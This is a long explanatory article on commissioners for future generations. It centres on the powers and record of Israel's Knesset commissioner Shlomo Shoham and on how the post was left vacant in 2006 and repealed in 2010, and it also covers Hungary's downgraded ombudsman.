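# The abolition of Israel's commissioner for future generations and the downgrading of Hungary's

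## What is a commissioner for future generations, and why would a state create one?

A commissioner for future generations is a public officer who speaks for the interests of future people when a state makes laws and policies. The officer cannot vote in parliament but has a right to be heard, and usually some access to ministries and their papers. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created such a post in 2001, and Hungary's parliament filled a more powerful one in 2008. Neither office lasted six years in its original form. Israel left its post empty after the first commissioner's term ended, and Hungary made its commissioner a deputy to another official.

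Public bodies that represent future generations are fairly new and still uncommon. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free. He found 25 bodies in 17 countries that had done this across many areas of policy, and 16 of the bodies still existed. The first four date from 1993, the year after the United Nations held its environment summit in Rio de Janeiro. He used sources in English, French and German, so he may have missed a few.

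### Why elected politicians may neglect the distant future

In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations panel on environment and development, explained why people leave burdens to later generations: "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". *Building Our Common Future* (Dirth and Kormann da Silva 2022) opens its review of institutions for future generations with this passage. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose 2024) gives a fuller list of reasons, drawn from the political scientist Michael MacKenzie. Living voters tend to prefer benefits that come soon, and politicians need results to show before the next election. Interest groups with short-term stakes also lobby politicians, and the unborn cannot push back.

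Preschool spending is one example. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* cites an estimate by the economist James Heckman and colleagues that one dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children yields about $12.20 in long-term gains to society. The estimate already discounts later gains at 5 percent a year, a rate at which a dollar due in twenty years counts as roughly 38 cents today.

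A preschool programme looks less attractive to a finance minister facing an election in two years. The government must pay the teachers now, with money that could fund a tax cut voters would notice at once. The four-year-olds will not start work for about fourteen years, after another three or four elections, and somebody else will take the credit. A later government may also cancel the programme halfway, which makes it less worth starting. These children at least have parents who vote, but people who will live beside a nuclear waste store in two centuries lack even that indirect voice.

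Democracies do not inevitably neglect future generations. González-Ricoy points out that they differ widely in how much debt they accumulate, how much they invest in education and how well they look after their forests. They all hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain these differences. Favouring the present may also sometimes be justified. If later generations will be richer, it may be fair to leave them some of the costs. González-Ricoy also cites work by the psychologist Shane Frederick, who found that people who seem to value future lives less are mostly unsure whether the promised benefits will reach anyone. When Frederick controlled for that doubt, the preference for present lives disappeared.

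The philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen have each argued that short-sighted politicians probably would not appoint someone to get in their way, or at least that any office they set up would be weak. Rose's comparison of eight independent offices counts against the strong version of that claim. Israel and Hungary gave their commissioners the widest formal powers in the group, and both did so in years of below-average growth and above-average unemployment, when one would expect the least patience for the long term. Campaigners and politicians had pressed together for Hungary's office, while the idea for Israel's came from a single member of parliament.

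The Knesset explained its reasons in a document that Rose quotes, acknowledging that politicians sometimes serve their voters' current concerns and hope that any later trouble will become "the problem of another government or another Knesset". Legislators may create a commissioner to check this habit in themselves. They may also want to look concerned without giving up much, and Rose allows that some parliaments create weak offices for that reason. The two motives are hard to tell apart at the time of the vote, because a new commissioner barely constrains politicians until he objects to a bill they care about.

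### A committee, a council or an independent officer

The remedy least disruptive to a parliament is a committee of its own members. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has existed since 1993, looks 20 to 50 years ahead. Its members can speak and vote in the chamber like any other legislator, but they also face re-election, so the electoral pressures described above apply fully to them.

An advisory council brings together people from outside government, typically employers, trade unions, environmental associations and academics, who agree on recommendations and send them to the government. Belgium's federal council is stronger than most because the government must give reasons when it rejects the council's advice. Such a council can claim broad backing, but most of its members represent living people with their own interests, and recommendations that both employers and unions accept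 may require little of either group.

Israel and Hungary chose an independent officer. In this model, the state picks one person, or occasionally a small commission, for their expertise. The officer usually cannot hold political office at the same time, and ministers cannot direct the work. A single officer can object to a bill without first persuading colleagues, and journalists know whom to contact. The drawback is that a government annoyed by the objections can easily single out the officer for blame.

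Independent officers have the worst survival record of the three types. Rose's wider survey found nine, of which four remained. Eight of the ten advisory councils were still at work, as were four of the six parliamentary committees and coordinating units inside government, counted together. The gap is wide enough to need explaining, although the numbers are small and in two of the five lost cases, Hungary and Wales, a new independent office replaced the old one.

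### The officer's usual tools

González-Ricoy distinguishes agencies, such as independent central banks, which make decisions on the state's behalf, from watchdogs, which advise and monitor but leave decisions to elected politicians. Commissioners for future generations are watchdogs, so most of their tools work by making it awkward for politicians to ignore their warnings.

A commissioner's most common tool is an opinion on a bill. The commissioner receives the draft, works out its effects over several decades, and reports to the committee in writing or in person. The committee is normally free to ignore the opinion. A few legislatures require more. In Wales, for example, public bodies must justify any departure from the commissioner's recommendations.

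Some officers have a legal right to see unpublished government material, since they often need it to give a useful opinion. Without this right, they can comment only on what ministries choose to release. Some can also investigate, often after a citizen complains. This makes them similar to an ombudsman, an independent officer, usually chosen by parliament, who looks into complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. Rose found that such rights were much less common than the power to advise.

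Almost every office can publish reports and talk to the press. Publicity matters because it is the only tool that reaches voters directly. A minister who can safely ignore a memo may reconsider once newspapers report on it.

Powers to delay or halt a decision are rare. Rose calls any instrument that forces the other side to respond "hard power", and by his count only four of the 25 bodies had one. Israel's commissioner could hold up a committee's debate while he prepared his opinion. Hungary's could suspend certain administrative decisions and bring cases to court. According to Rose's supplement to *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, no office anywhere had a formal veto over draft laws, and the Israeli power worked like a temporary veto only because the commissioner had no deadline.

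### Insulation in law and in practice

An officer who criticises the government needs some protection from it. This protection, called insulation, may be a fixed term, a secure budget or a high bar to repeal. Rose ranks the possible legal bases for the office from none at all, through government decrees and rules of procedure, to an act of parliament and finally the constitution. Each step up makes the office harder to remove, at least on paper.

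An office that is independent in law may still depend on the government in practice. Norway's parliament created an ombudsman for children in 1981 and declared it independent. But the government appoints the ombudsman, and the office is tied to the ministry responsible for children and has no real control over its own budget. Tosi (2024) concludes in *The Environmental Issue and the Representation of Future Generations* that these ties have limited the ombudsman's freedom of action. Judging how independent an officer is therefore requires knowing who pays the staff, who decides on reappointment, and whether one party can change the rules by itself.

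Formal safeguards can fail for political reasons too. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds majority of parliament to elect the officer. If no party comes close to two-thirds, the government and opposition have to agree on a candidate. If the governing party has two-thirds of the seats, it can elect its own candidate without the opposition's support.

González-Ricoy acknowledges that insulation also has drawbacks. Freeing officials from elections does not make them care about future generations. They may have partisan aims of their own, and the people they claim to represent can neither appoint them nor complain. Parliament can reduce that danger with a narrow mandate and close control of the budget, but both give politicians back some of the leverage that insulation was meant to remove. In survey experiments by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, giving a policy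 to an independent body also did not make people more willing to back long-term investments. Jacobs and Matthews attribute this to citizens knowing little about the officials in charge and so having no particular reason to trust them. This is a problem for a commissioner, who may need public support to keep the post.

### Four ways to end or weaken an office

The most visible way to undo such an office is formal abolition, in which parliament repeals the law that created it. If that law is an ordinary statute, an ordinary majority can normally repeal it. González-Ricoy argues that an institution this easy to undo may be worse than having none, because people make long-term investments expecting it to last.

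A state can also stop the office's work without such a vote, by leaving the post empty when its holder leaves. The law then stays in force with no one to use it. This happened to France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 over President Chirac's decision to resume nuclear tests. The government did not replace him, and it repealed the decree that had set up the council only in 2003. In Israel, too, the vacancy came before the repeal. The commissioner's post fell vacant in 2006, but the law that had created it stayed in force for years.

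A government can weaken a commissioner by cutting the office's budget, without changing the law or removing the officer. A commissioner without lawyers or analysts cannot read every bill, let alone investigate complaints, and the government can present the cut as a routine saving. Budget cuts are easier to reverse than the other methods. In Malta, the members of a similar body stepped down because they had so little funding, and the government then gave the body more money and staff.

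In a merger, the state folds the office into a larger one. The officer may keep the title and much of the subject matter, but now has a superior, who may control the staff and decide which cases go forward. Hungary did this. Mergers are the hardest of the four to assess from outside, because a government can truthfully say that the post still exists. An assessment should therefore look at which powers the officer can still use without asking permission.

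### Timeline of the two cases

- **2001, Israel.** The Knesset amends the law that governs its own work and creates the commissioner's post. Shlomo Shoham, a judge, becomes its first and only holder.
- **2006, Israel.** Shoham's term ends and no successor follows. The law remains in force.
- **2007, Hungary.** Parliament decides to create a separate ombudsman for future generations.
- **2008, Hungary.** The first commissioner takes office.
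- **2010–2011, Israel.** The Knesset moves to repeal the law. Tosi dates the repeal to 2011, while a thesis on the commission by Aharon Lavi ends its history in 2010.
- **2011, Hungary.** Parliament adopts a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, and an act that reorganises the country's ombudsmen.
- **January 2012, Hungary.** The new rules take effect. The post becomes that of a deputy under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, now the single national ombudsman.
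- **21 February 2017, Hungary.** Parliament elects Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, as deputy for six years. Daily News Hungary, in *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*, gives the vote as 178 to 5.
- **7 December 2022, Hungary.** Bándi wins another six years with 163 votes in favour, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022).
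- **5 December 2025, Hungary.** Bándi is still in the post and publishes a statement on urban soils for World Soil Day, the Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations' *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye a talaj világnapja alkalmából* (2025).
- **August 2026, Hungary.** The Tisza party is in government. Fidesz, which governed when parliament downgraded the post, is in opposition, as Euractiv's *Le Parlement hongrois élit une responsable en charge de la lutte contre la corruption* shows.

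## What could Israel's commissioner do, and what did he do with it?

### From a private bill to Amendment 14

The Israeli post began as a private bill, one proposed by members of the Knesset rather than the government. Its main sponsor was Yosef Lapid, who led the small secular party Shinui. On 31 July 2000 the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee met to vote on sending the bill to its first reading, the first of three votes in the full chamber that turn a bill into law. The minutes, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000), list only two members present, Lapid and the chairman, Amnon Rubinstein. The committee's legal adviser was Shlomo Shoham, who later became the commissioner.

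Lapid's text was then a freestanding Future Generations Commission Bill. It passed its first reading on 21 November 2000, and the Knesset enacted it on 19 March 2001 as Amendment 14 to the Knesset Law, which governs parliament's own procedures. In an early paper, Shoham's office, which called itself the Knesset Commission for Future Generations in English, described itself as an organ of parliament with the same legal footing as the committees and the Speaker. The commissioner therefore had rights inside the Knesset, but his only authority over the government was a right to demand information.

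In their explanatory notes, the sponsors raised concerns about pollution, harm to pension funds, genetic engineering and the side effects of new technology. Their example of a failure to think ahead was the Millennium Bug, a date fault in older software that had recently cost governments and companies a great deal to repair.

The notes refer to generations not yet born, but the law, the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), doesn't define "future generations", only which issues are of particular relevance to them. Two decades later, five members tried to revive the office with a bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), which limited the term to people not yet born who will one day belong to the state's population. Shoham had no such limit. Much of his work concerned children already at school, and some members of the Knesset doubted that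 this was his job.

### What the law let him do

Section 30 lists twelve subjects: science, technology, development, education, health, quality of life, the economy, demography, law, the environment, natural resources, and planning and building. An issue fell within the commissioner's remit if it had a considerable effect on future generations in one of these areas, and the Constitution Committee could add others. Technology would today include AI. The list leaves out defence and foreign affairs, a large omission in Israel but probably a prudent one, because the office needed supporters in every party.

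The Knesset's secretariat had to send the commissioner every bill that members or ministers tabled. Committees had to send him the regulations that came to them for approval or consultation, unless a law made the matter confidential. He notified the Speaker of the bills he thought relevant, and the Speaker told the chairs of the committees concerned. He notified the committees directly about relevant regulations. The chairs then had to invite him to the debate and agree a date with him that left him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. He could also attend any other committee meeting, although he needed the chair's permission if the law made the meeting secret.

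If the commissioner gave an opinion on a bill, the full chamber received a summary, though members could vote against his advice. An opinion finished before the first reading appeared in the bill's explanatory notes. A later one appeared in an annex to the version the committee submitted for the second and third readings.

The commissioner could also write reports on his own initiative, and the responsible committee had to discuss them. The full chamber had to debate his annual report. His office's early paper claims that he had the authority to initiate bills, but the law did not give it to him. He could recommend legislation, but a member or a minister had to introduce it.

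His strongest right outside the chamber was access to information. Section 35 let him demand any document he needed from the bodies inspected by the State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor. These include ministries, local authorities and state companies. The responsible minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to release any harmless part of the document. Nobody had to hand over information that another law protected.

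### Appointment, removal and money

The Speaker appointed the commissioner, with the approval of the House Committee, from a shortlist of at least two names. A panel of three Knesset committee chairs and three academics chosen by the House Committee drew up the list, and a candidate needed four of the six votes. Every candidate had to hold a degree, have five years' professional experience in one of the twelve subjects, and have stayed out of party politics for the previous two years.

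The commissioner served a five-year term. The Commission's English translation mentions one further term, but the Hebrew text refers to further terms, so the Speaker could reappoint the same person repeatedly. The Speaker could remove him early, with the House Committee's agreement and after a hearing, for conduct unbefitting the post, permanent incapacity, or a conviction that made him unfit to serve. These limits meant that a commissioner whose opinions annoyed the coalition was fairly safe until his term ended.

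After that the law protected the office much less. The Speaker was supposed to appoint a successor between 90 and 30 days before the term ended, but only "as far as possible", and the law set no consequence for missing the deadline. It also required the Speaker to name a substitute from the commissioner's staff, who would exercise all the commissioner's powers during any vacancy. The Knesset nonetheless left the post empty after Shoham.

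The commissioner's office had its own line in the Knesset's budget, which made it harder to cut its funding without anyone noticing. But the House Committee decided how many staff the commissioner could have and on what terms, and this turned out to matter more than the separate budget line.

### The power of delay

The commissioner's power to delay was implied by section 34(e), the rule on invitations, which guaranteed him reasonable time. If he was not ready, he could ask the committee to wait, and the law set no maximum number of days, which is why Rose compares the power to a temporary veto. The NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports that the World Future Council, a foundation that campaigns for such offices, similarly credited the commission with an informal veto over law-making.

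The Hebrew wording supports only a weaker reading, in which the committee chair decides how much time is reasonable, taking the subject into account. The Commission's translation puts "at his discretion" just after a reference to the commissioner, so an English reader could easily conclude that Shoham set the timetable. But a chair who thought two weeks were enough could go ahead then, and the law gave the commissioner no way to appeal.

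Shoham described the power just as modestly at the time. In February 2004 he told a Knesset subcommittee that he could announce that he was intervening in a bill and then request a delay until he had submitted his opinion. In August he said that he had no veto and should not have one, because nobody had elected him. But he still thought his authority to intervene in legislation was among the greatest of any unelected person in Israel.

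Even a request to wait can hurt a bill's chances. A committee that wants to finish a bill before the recess may lose months if it waits three weeks, and a coalition that holds together today may not do so in the spring. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes Shoham as writing that a commissioner who holds up a bill "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". He therefore rarely invoked the power, and then only implicitly and behind the scenes. He depended on the people he would have antagonised, since committee chairs decided how much time he got and the House Committee decided on his staff.

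According to the Commission's own flow chart of the legislative process, a committee could agree changes to a bill with the commissioner in advance, and he then did not need to submit an opinion. A sponsor who compromised could therefore avoid both a delay and a critical annex. The power probably had most of its effect through such agreements, but they leave little trace in the minutes, so nobody can say how often Shoham used it.

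Some members resented the power anyway. When the House Committee discussed abolishing the post in November 2010, Shoham acknowledged complaints about delays. According to the Knesset's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), he said that the office did not hold up laws and that he would not mind losing the clause.

### One bill: the railway's assets

The law called for a first appointment within six months, and Shoham took up the post on 1 January 2002. The clearest result he cites is a bill from his first year and a half that moved the railway from the Ports and Railways Authority to a separate company, Israel Railways.

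Transport is not one of the twelve subjects, so he had to connect the bill to those that are. In June 2003 he argued for it to the subcommittee on environmental, health and economic grounds. He said that road accidents and air pollution from traffic were killing people, and that in four or five years the roads would be too full to drive on. He also said the state could not restrict private cars until it offered people a real alternative. Israel had only about 700 kilometres of track to build, which he said a medium-sized European railway company would manage in two or three years. These remarks are in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 1 מישיבת ועדת המשנה של ועדת הכנסת* (2003).

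The Economics Committee discussed who would keep the railway's property. The subcommittee's chairman, Omri Sharon, a member of the governing Likud party and the prime minister's son, pointed out that the state had joined the railway to the ports so that port profits would pay for trains. Shoham answered that, according to figures he had obtained, the ports had not passed on the share they owed for development. If the railway now separated from the ports without its assets, it would lose the subsidy and have nothing to borrow against.

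The Economics Committee left the assets, worth more than 5 billion shekels, with the railway after what Shoham called a very hard debate. He said in February 2004 that the committee's chairman had taken his side and that, thanks to his office, the law now reserved the assets for developing the railway.

Shoham's account is good evidence that the office had influence, although he is claiming the credit himself. He identifies a particular clause, a sum and the committee that agreed to it. Sharon, who knew the subject, questioned the economics but not the claim that the office had made a difference. Shoham also gave the law part of the credit for the larger budgets the railway received afterwards, which is more doubtful because a government can have many reasons to spend money on trains.

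### Five years of output

At the 2010 meeting, Shoham gave the totals for his whole term. His office had intervened in 273 matters, including 93 bills. It had submitted 145 opinions and position papers and made 73 recommendations for legislation. That averages one new matter a week and about 19 bills a year.

The 93 bills are those in which the office intervened, whether or not they passed or the Knesset changed them because of Shoham. He said that he had usually supported a bill in principle and asked for amendments, with the law on Israel's coasts as a possible exception. So even when a bill he had worked on became law, the vote shows little about his influence, and one would have to compare the drafts to judge it.

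Shoham's best attempt to measure his success came at a Knesset subcommittee meeting in February 2004. The minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 2 לוועדת המשנה (של ועדת הכנסת)* (2004), also show why success is hard to measure. Israel's Finance Ministry attaches to each budget an omnibus bill, the Arrangements Law, which changes dozens of unrelated laws at once. In December 2003 Shoham's office had contested about ten of its items, including cuts to child allowances, a fund for children at risk, the long school day, public housing and water levies. He said about 80 percent of these had been resolved, mostly because the items never made it into the law.

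He added that the office had played a part but could not claim all of them. In the same meeting he said the ministry sometimes put items into the bill as bargaining chips, to be taken out later. If so, some of the 80 percent would have disappeared without him. Other members, ministries and campaigners were also opposing many of the same clauses. The figure is best read as a measure of how often the outcome matched his position, whether or not he caused it.

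His part in the remaining cases varies quite a bit:

- On the law that integrates children with special needs into ordinary schools, he worked with Likud members to keep a cutback out of the Arrangements Law. His office contributed an argument about cost: each child who dropped out of ordinary schooling and into special education would cost 150,000 shekels a year. This was a joint success, and Israel's High Court was pressing the government to carry out the law as well.
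- On pensions, he sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law and warned that the funds' deficit, which he put at 137 billion shekels in 2003 and 147 billion in 2004, would fall on the next generation. In 2010 he said that his office had been the first to take up a higher retirement age in the Knesset. It may well have been, but a reform of that size needed the finance minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Shoham himself had remarked in 2004 that it took courage.
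- A law setting up a national council for civilian research and development passed with his support. In June 2003 he was already asking how anyone would implement it.
- On the committee that approves national infrastructure, he wanted to replace ministry representatives with three to five independent professionals. In February 2004 he was still making the case.
- His office persuaded members to propose a basic law, Israel's equivalent of a constitutional chapter, on sustainable development. The ministers who vet legislation asked him to drop the word "basic", and he agreed. The bill was still with them in August 2004.

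Shoham had more success defending existing programmes and amending bills already in progress than starting something new, as one would expect from his powers. He could sit in on committee meetings once a bill got there, but ministers decided whether his own ideas reached that stage. When he suggested a five-year budget to Meir Sheetrit, a minister, Sheetrit laughed and offered to settle for five days.

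Some of the office's work aimed to change attitudes more than laws. Early in 2004 it staged a mock trial in the Knesset, in which children asked politicians whether they took children into account when voting. A member of Shoham's staff reported that three eight o'clock news programmes had covered it. Shoham thought people finally understood what the office was for.

### Three half-time posts

The office did all this with very few people. In June 2003 it had three half-time posts for its twelve subjects. One person covered the environment, another covered education and health, and the third coordinated everything. Nobody was formally in charge of the economy, demography, planning, quality of life, science or technology. Shoham told the subcommittee that he could not have done a hundredth of the work without unpaid help from research bodies such as the Technion and Tel Aviv University.

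He had asked for more. Before starting, he consulted an organisational adviser and drew up what he considered a minimal plan, which the House Committee cut. He recalled members telling him that the state was under siege and had no money, and that he only wanted to look after his own bureau and official car, though he had no such car. The posts he was requesting in 2003 would have fitted within his existing budget, but he needed the House Committee's permission to spend it on staff.

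By February 2004 the subcommittee had backed four additional half-time posts for the commissioner but refused him a legal trainee, which he was requesting again. Part of the hesitation came from the Knesset's legal department, which had feared that the new office would encroach on its work. Sharon said that this quarrel was over and that it was a pity to bring it up.

Sharon also worried that the outside bodies that volunteered research for the office might end up shaping its conclusions. Shoham replied that he often rejected their positions, and that on the Gulf of Eilat, for example, he had three or four conflicting opinions to choose from. Relying on them was still a weakness, because an office with half a post for the environment could not check much of what a university department sent it.

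### What members made of the office

The reception was friendly, but few members attended the subcommittee's meetings. Only one other member, Inbal Gavrieli, came to the first, which Sharon opened by thanking all the members who had fought for their right to sit on the subcommittee. At the next meeting Sharon was the only member present, and in August 2004 he was alone again until Roni Bar-On, who chaired the House Committee, joined him partway through.

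Shoham admitted that some people had been cynical about the office in its first year, and he blamed this partly on its name. He found the name bombastic and would have preferred "commissioner for sustainable development". Some also expected him to act immediately. On the day he was appointed, a committee was discussing the national infrastructure bill, and the left-wing member Naomi Chazan shouted, "Where is the commissioner for future generations?", but he decided to study the subject first.

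Scope was a harder problem than the name. Shoham conceded that almost anything the Knesset debates will affect future generations somehow, and he tried to limit himself to matters that clearly did and where he could make a difference. The two members at the first meeting disagreed about what those were. Gavrieli thought the office should concentrate on the environment because damage there cannot be undone, whereas the Knesset could correct a mistake in this year's special education budget next year. Sharon thought education and the character of society mattered more for the future, even though nobody could put numbers on them.

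Gavrieli also disliked the office's habit of appealing to savings, which she felt lowered its value. Shoham agreed and said he did it more and more, because members were easier to persuade when he told them something would cost them more. This is awkward for an office meant to raise considerations that politicians leave out, because savings that arrive within a few years are the long-term benefits a finance ministry is most likely to notice without help.

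By August 2004, when Shoham presented his second annual report, Sharon had a more basic objection. According to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת המשנה (של ועדת הכנסת)* (2004), he thought the office should check that the state was going in the right direction, not try to lead it there. Shoham pointed to section 32, which let him make recommendations on whatever he saw fit. He had been in the room when members drafted the law and remembered that they wanted the post to have a creative side, because someone who only reacts to bills can rarely change their direction.

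Shoham questioned his own authority to decide what was good for people's grandchildren, and concluded that he should mainly preserve their ability to choose for themselves. Even if building on the last open stretch of Tel Aviv's seafront were a good idea, he saw no reason why this generation was entitled to use all of it. He felt the same about the potash in the Dead Sea. Sharon liked the principle but doubted that it would decide many cases. He argued that the country's founders had built industry and towns without much thought for the environment, and that their descendants were better off for it. He said neither he nor Shoham could know whether building something or leaving it unbuilt would do later generations more harm.

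## How and why did the Knesset end its commission?

The Knesset ended the commission in two steps. In November 2006 Shoham's term ran out and the Speaker did not appoint a successor. In December 2010 the Knesset repealed the chapter of law that had created the post. Many accounts treat the two steps as one event. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča 2024), a bachelor's thesis, dates the abolition to 2007, and other writers give 2006. Those dates refer to the vacancy, because the law was still in force in both years.

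### The vacancy of November 2006

By the time Shoham's term ended, Shinui, the party behind his post, was no longer in the Knesset. It had won 15 seats in 2003 and joined the government, but it split early in 2006 and won no seats in the March election. The new governing party, Kadima, was not particularly attached to Lapid's idea. Dalia Itzik, a Kadima member, became Speaker, and only the Speaker could start the search for a new commissioner.

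Itzik gave 28 November as the end of Shoham's term, which puts the legal deadline for naming a successor in the last days of October. Labor member Shelly Yachimovich said the deadline had passed on 28 October. When the House Committee discussed the matter on 30 October, Itzik had not yet set up the panel that was supposed to draw up a shortlist.

The Knesset House Committee's minutes of that meeting, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006), record her explanation. She said the war in Lebanon that summer had left nobody free to deal with the appointment, and that in any case she had concluded the office should not exist. The war is a weak excuse, because the fighting stopped in mid-August and the period for appointing a successor only opened at the end of that month.

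Her second, more serious reason was that members from both right and left had told her the commission was superfluous. She had consulted Avraham Poraz, one of the law's original sponsors, who called it a failure and allowed her to quote him. She added that in her 14 years in the Knesset she had never received a paper from the commission, though it had existed for only five of those years.

### A repeal bill in a hurry

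Avigdor Itzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition in the Knesset, had meanwhile tabled a bill to repeal the law. A private bill normally has to wait 45 days before its first debate in the full chamber, and the House Committee was deciding that day only whether to waive the wait, as Itzhaki had requested. It could do so if it found the bill important or urgent, or for other special reasons. His request came last that morning, after five motions of no confidence, Avigdor Lieberman's entry into the government and a bitter row over a bill to let 80 members expel a colleague.

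Itzhaki said he agreed with the principle of looking after future generations. He had known Shoham since his time as director-general of the Prime Minister's Office, and had not made much use of the commission's work. He doubted that a retired judge was the right person for the job. He proposed repealing the law now and writing a better one very soon. If the Speaker appointed somebody first, that person would have a five-year term, and the Knesset would find it hard to change the arrangement.

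This was a fair argument about timing, but the bill did not mention any replacement. Yachimovich said she had looked hard for the good will in it. She agreed the office needed a review, but thought the Knesset could have held one during the session that had just gone by. She saw the rush to undo a carefully prepared law as a good example of why the Knesset needed a commissioner.

The committee's chair, Ruhama Avraham, defended the delay in appointing a commissioner by arguing that the search would have started if Itzhaki had not tabled his bill. Itzik argued that the bill was urgent because the post was still unfilled and the law would otherwise force her to appoint someone.

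Shoham, already on pre-retirement leave, came to defend the office. Yaakov Margi, from the ultra-Orthodox party Shas, asked for the commission's staff to leave so that members could speak freely, and Avraham sent Shoham out with them. Zehava Gal-On, of the left-wing party Meretz, pointed out that corporate lobbyists routinely sat through debates that concerned their clients, and said she had never seen the committee send anyone out like this before.

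Reuven Rivlin of Likud, who had been Speaker until that spring, made the most careful objection. He had many criticisms of the law himself, including of the commissioner's salary, but the Knesset had worked on it for more than a year and a half, and he thought a repeal deserved the same effort. He saw no harm in deciding after 29 November, because the Speaker could appoint someone temporarily. Avraham doubted that it was right to appoint a person and then remove them, but the law required a substitute.

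The committee waived the waiting period by 15 votes to 4, and members expected the chamber to take up the bill that Wednesday, but the bill never became law. Once the commissioner's term had ended, the post was vacant, so opponents of the commission had less reason to pursue its abolition.

### Four years without a commissioner

Itzik had told the committee that the commission's staff were very good people who would move to other jobs. Some did move to other posts in the Knesset, but others lost their jobs, according to Akerman and Grama in *נציבות הדורות הבאים*, a position paper from Reichman University in Israel.

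The fullest account of these years comes from Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, the former deputy commissioner, whom Kopča interviewed for his thesis. She did not let him record the conversation, so he worked from notes and acknowledges that he lost some details. She also had an obvious stake in the matter. But her account includes two episodes that are missing from the committee minutes.

The first is a petition to the Supreme Court, which Rachlevsky said had asked for a new commissioner. She considered the failure to appoint a successor a breach of the law. No appointment followed, and she did not say who brought the case or whether the court ruled on it.

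The second is a proposal to move the commission into the Research and Information Center, the Knesset's research service. Rachlevsky said that the head of the service refused because they did not want to supervise something controversial. Akerman and Grama describe a compromise in which the service took over the commission's employees and research work. Both accounts may be true if the service accepted analysts but not a commissioner with opinions of his own. In either case, the service did not gain the commission's right to advise the Knesset on what it should do.

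Rachlevsky thought that if the politicians disliked how Shoham worked, they could have appointed a commissioner closer to their expectations, and she was surprised that they had not. Shoham had made a similar suggestion in 2006, when he told the House Committee that he was leaving anyway and that it could pay the next commissioner less.

The post stayed empty after Rivlin returned as Speaker in 2009, even though he had argued in 2006 for a proper debate and a temporary appointment. By then the Knesset had been ignoring its own law for more than two years, and a Speaker who wanted to apply it would have had to rebuild the office from nothing.

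### The repeal of 2010

The sponsors of the second repeal bill were Yariv Levin of Likud, who by then chaired the House Committee, and Moshe Gafni of the ultra-Orthodox party United Torah Judaism. Its single operative line declared chapter 8 of the Knesset Law void. The bill had already passed a preliminary vote in the chamber, by a large majority according to Gafni. On 23 November 2010 the House Committee met to prepare it for its first reading. Levin had met Shoham twice beforehand and told the committee that they had not yet agreed on anything.

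Gafni said he had opposed the law from the start. Elected members, he said, were already overseen by the Knesset's legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the High Court, where anyone who lost an argument in committee could go. He thought members' standing had fallen so far that it endangered democracy, and he did not want another unelected overseer. He also disliked the commissioner's Hebrew title, *natziv*, which had been the title of the British High Commissioner who governed the country before independence. Gafni joked that Israel might ask the British prime minister to send one.

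Gafni also complained that the Knesset was breaking its own law. Yachimovich had made the same complaint in 2006, but she wanted the Speaker to obey the law, whereas Gafni wanted the Knesset to repeal it. His point about consistency is sound, but it justifies filling the post as much as abolishing it.

Rachel Adatto of Kadima thought the office had become redundant because attitudes to the environment had changed completely since 2001. Israel now had a strong environment ministry, campaigners took part in committee work, and many Knesset members had taken up environmental issues. She sat with Dov Khenin and Nitzan Horowitz on a committee concerned with the environment and health. It had recently toured a region where a company hoped to extract oil from shale, and she could not see what a commissioner would have added to the visit.

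Her argument works best for the environment, which was only part of the commissioner's remit. It also assumes that well-informed members will act on what they know. Khenin, of the left-wing party Hadash, doubted this. He thought that modern political systems have a structural bias towards the short term, and that good intentions do not remove it. He and Horowitz had represented the Knesset at the Copenhagen climate summit at the end of 2009, where, he said, governments all agreed in principle that certain decisions were important but then could not take them. He expected the bias to be worse in Israel, where urgent problems constantly take priority over everything else.

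Khenin had not been in the Knesset in Shoham's time, and admitted that he could not say exactly what had gone wrong. He asked for a study day and a narrower office instead of repeal, and presented the commissioner as a helper who did not supervise or restrict anyone. In 2006, however, Rivlin had said that the law's purpose was to stand up to members, not to help them. The two defences are hard to reconcile. Khenin made the office sound harmless enough for Adatto to ask why the Knesset needed it, and Rivlin described something close to what Gafni feared.

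### What Shoham offered to give up

Shoham came to the meeting ready to bargain. He suggested that the Knesset could drop both the power of delay and the committees' duty to invite the commissioner to debates. He would accept the title of adviser, and thought the next holder should be a professor of ecology rather than a judge. He also suggested a smaller staff, because the Research and Information Center had grown a great deal since 2001 and could do much of the work.

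A coalition of student and environmental groups had prepared its own compromise. Aharon Ariel Lavi, who had worked on it for the National Union of Israeli Students, said it removed every feature that had caused trouble, including the commissioner's ability to hold up laws. Horowitz, a Meretz member who liked the plan, said the office would also stay out of foreign affairs and defence and respect the independence of committee chairs, and that each new Knesset could replace the commissioner.

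Levin turned all of this down. He told the students that their version, which added a public council to direct the commissioner's work, was much worse than the existing law. He also saw no use in changing the commissioner's title, which he thought described the office accurately. He did agree that members needed good forecasts and was willing to let the research service start studies on its own initiative, which it could not do at the time. But he wanted it to supply data and leave the recommendations to politicians.

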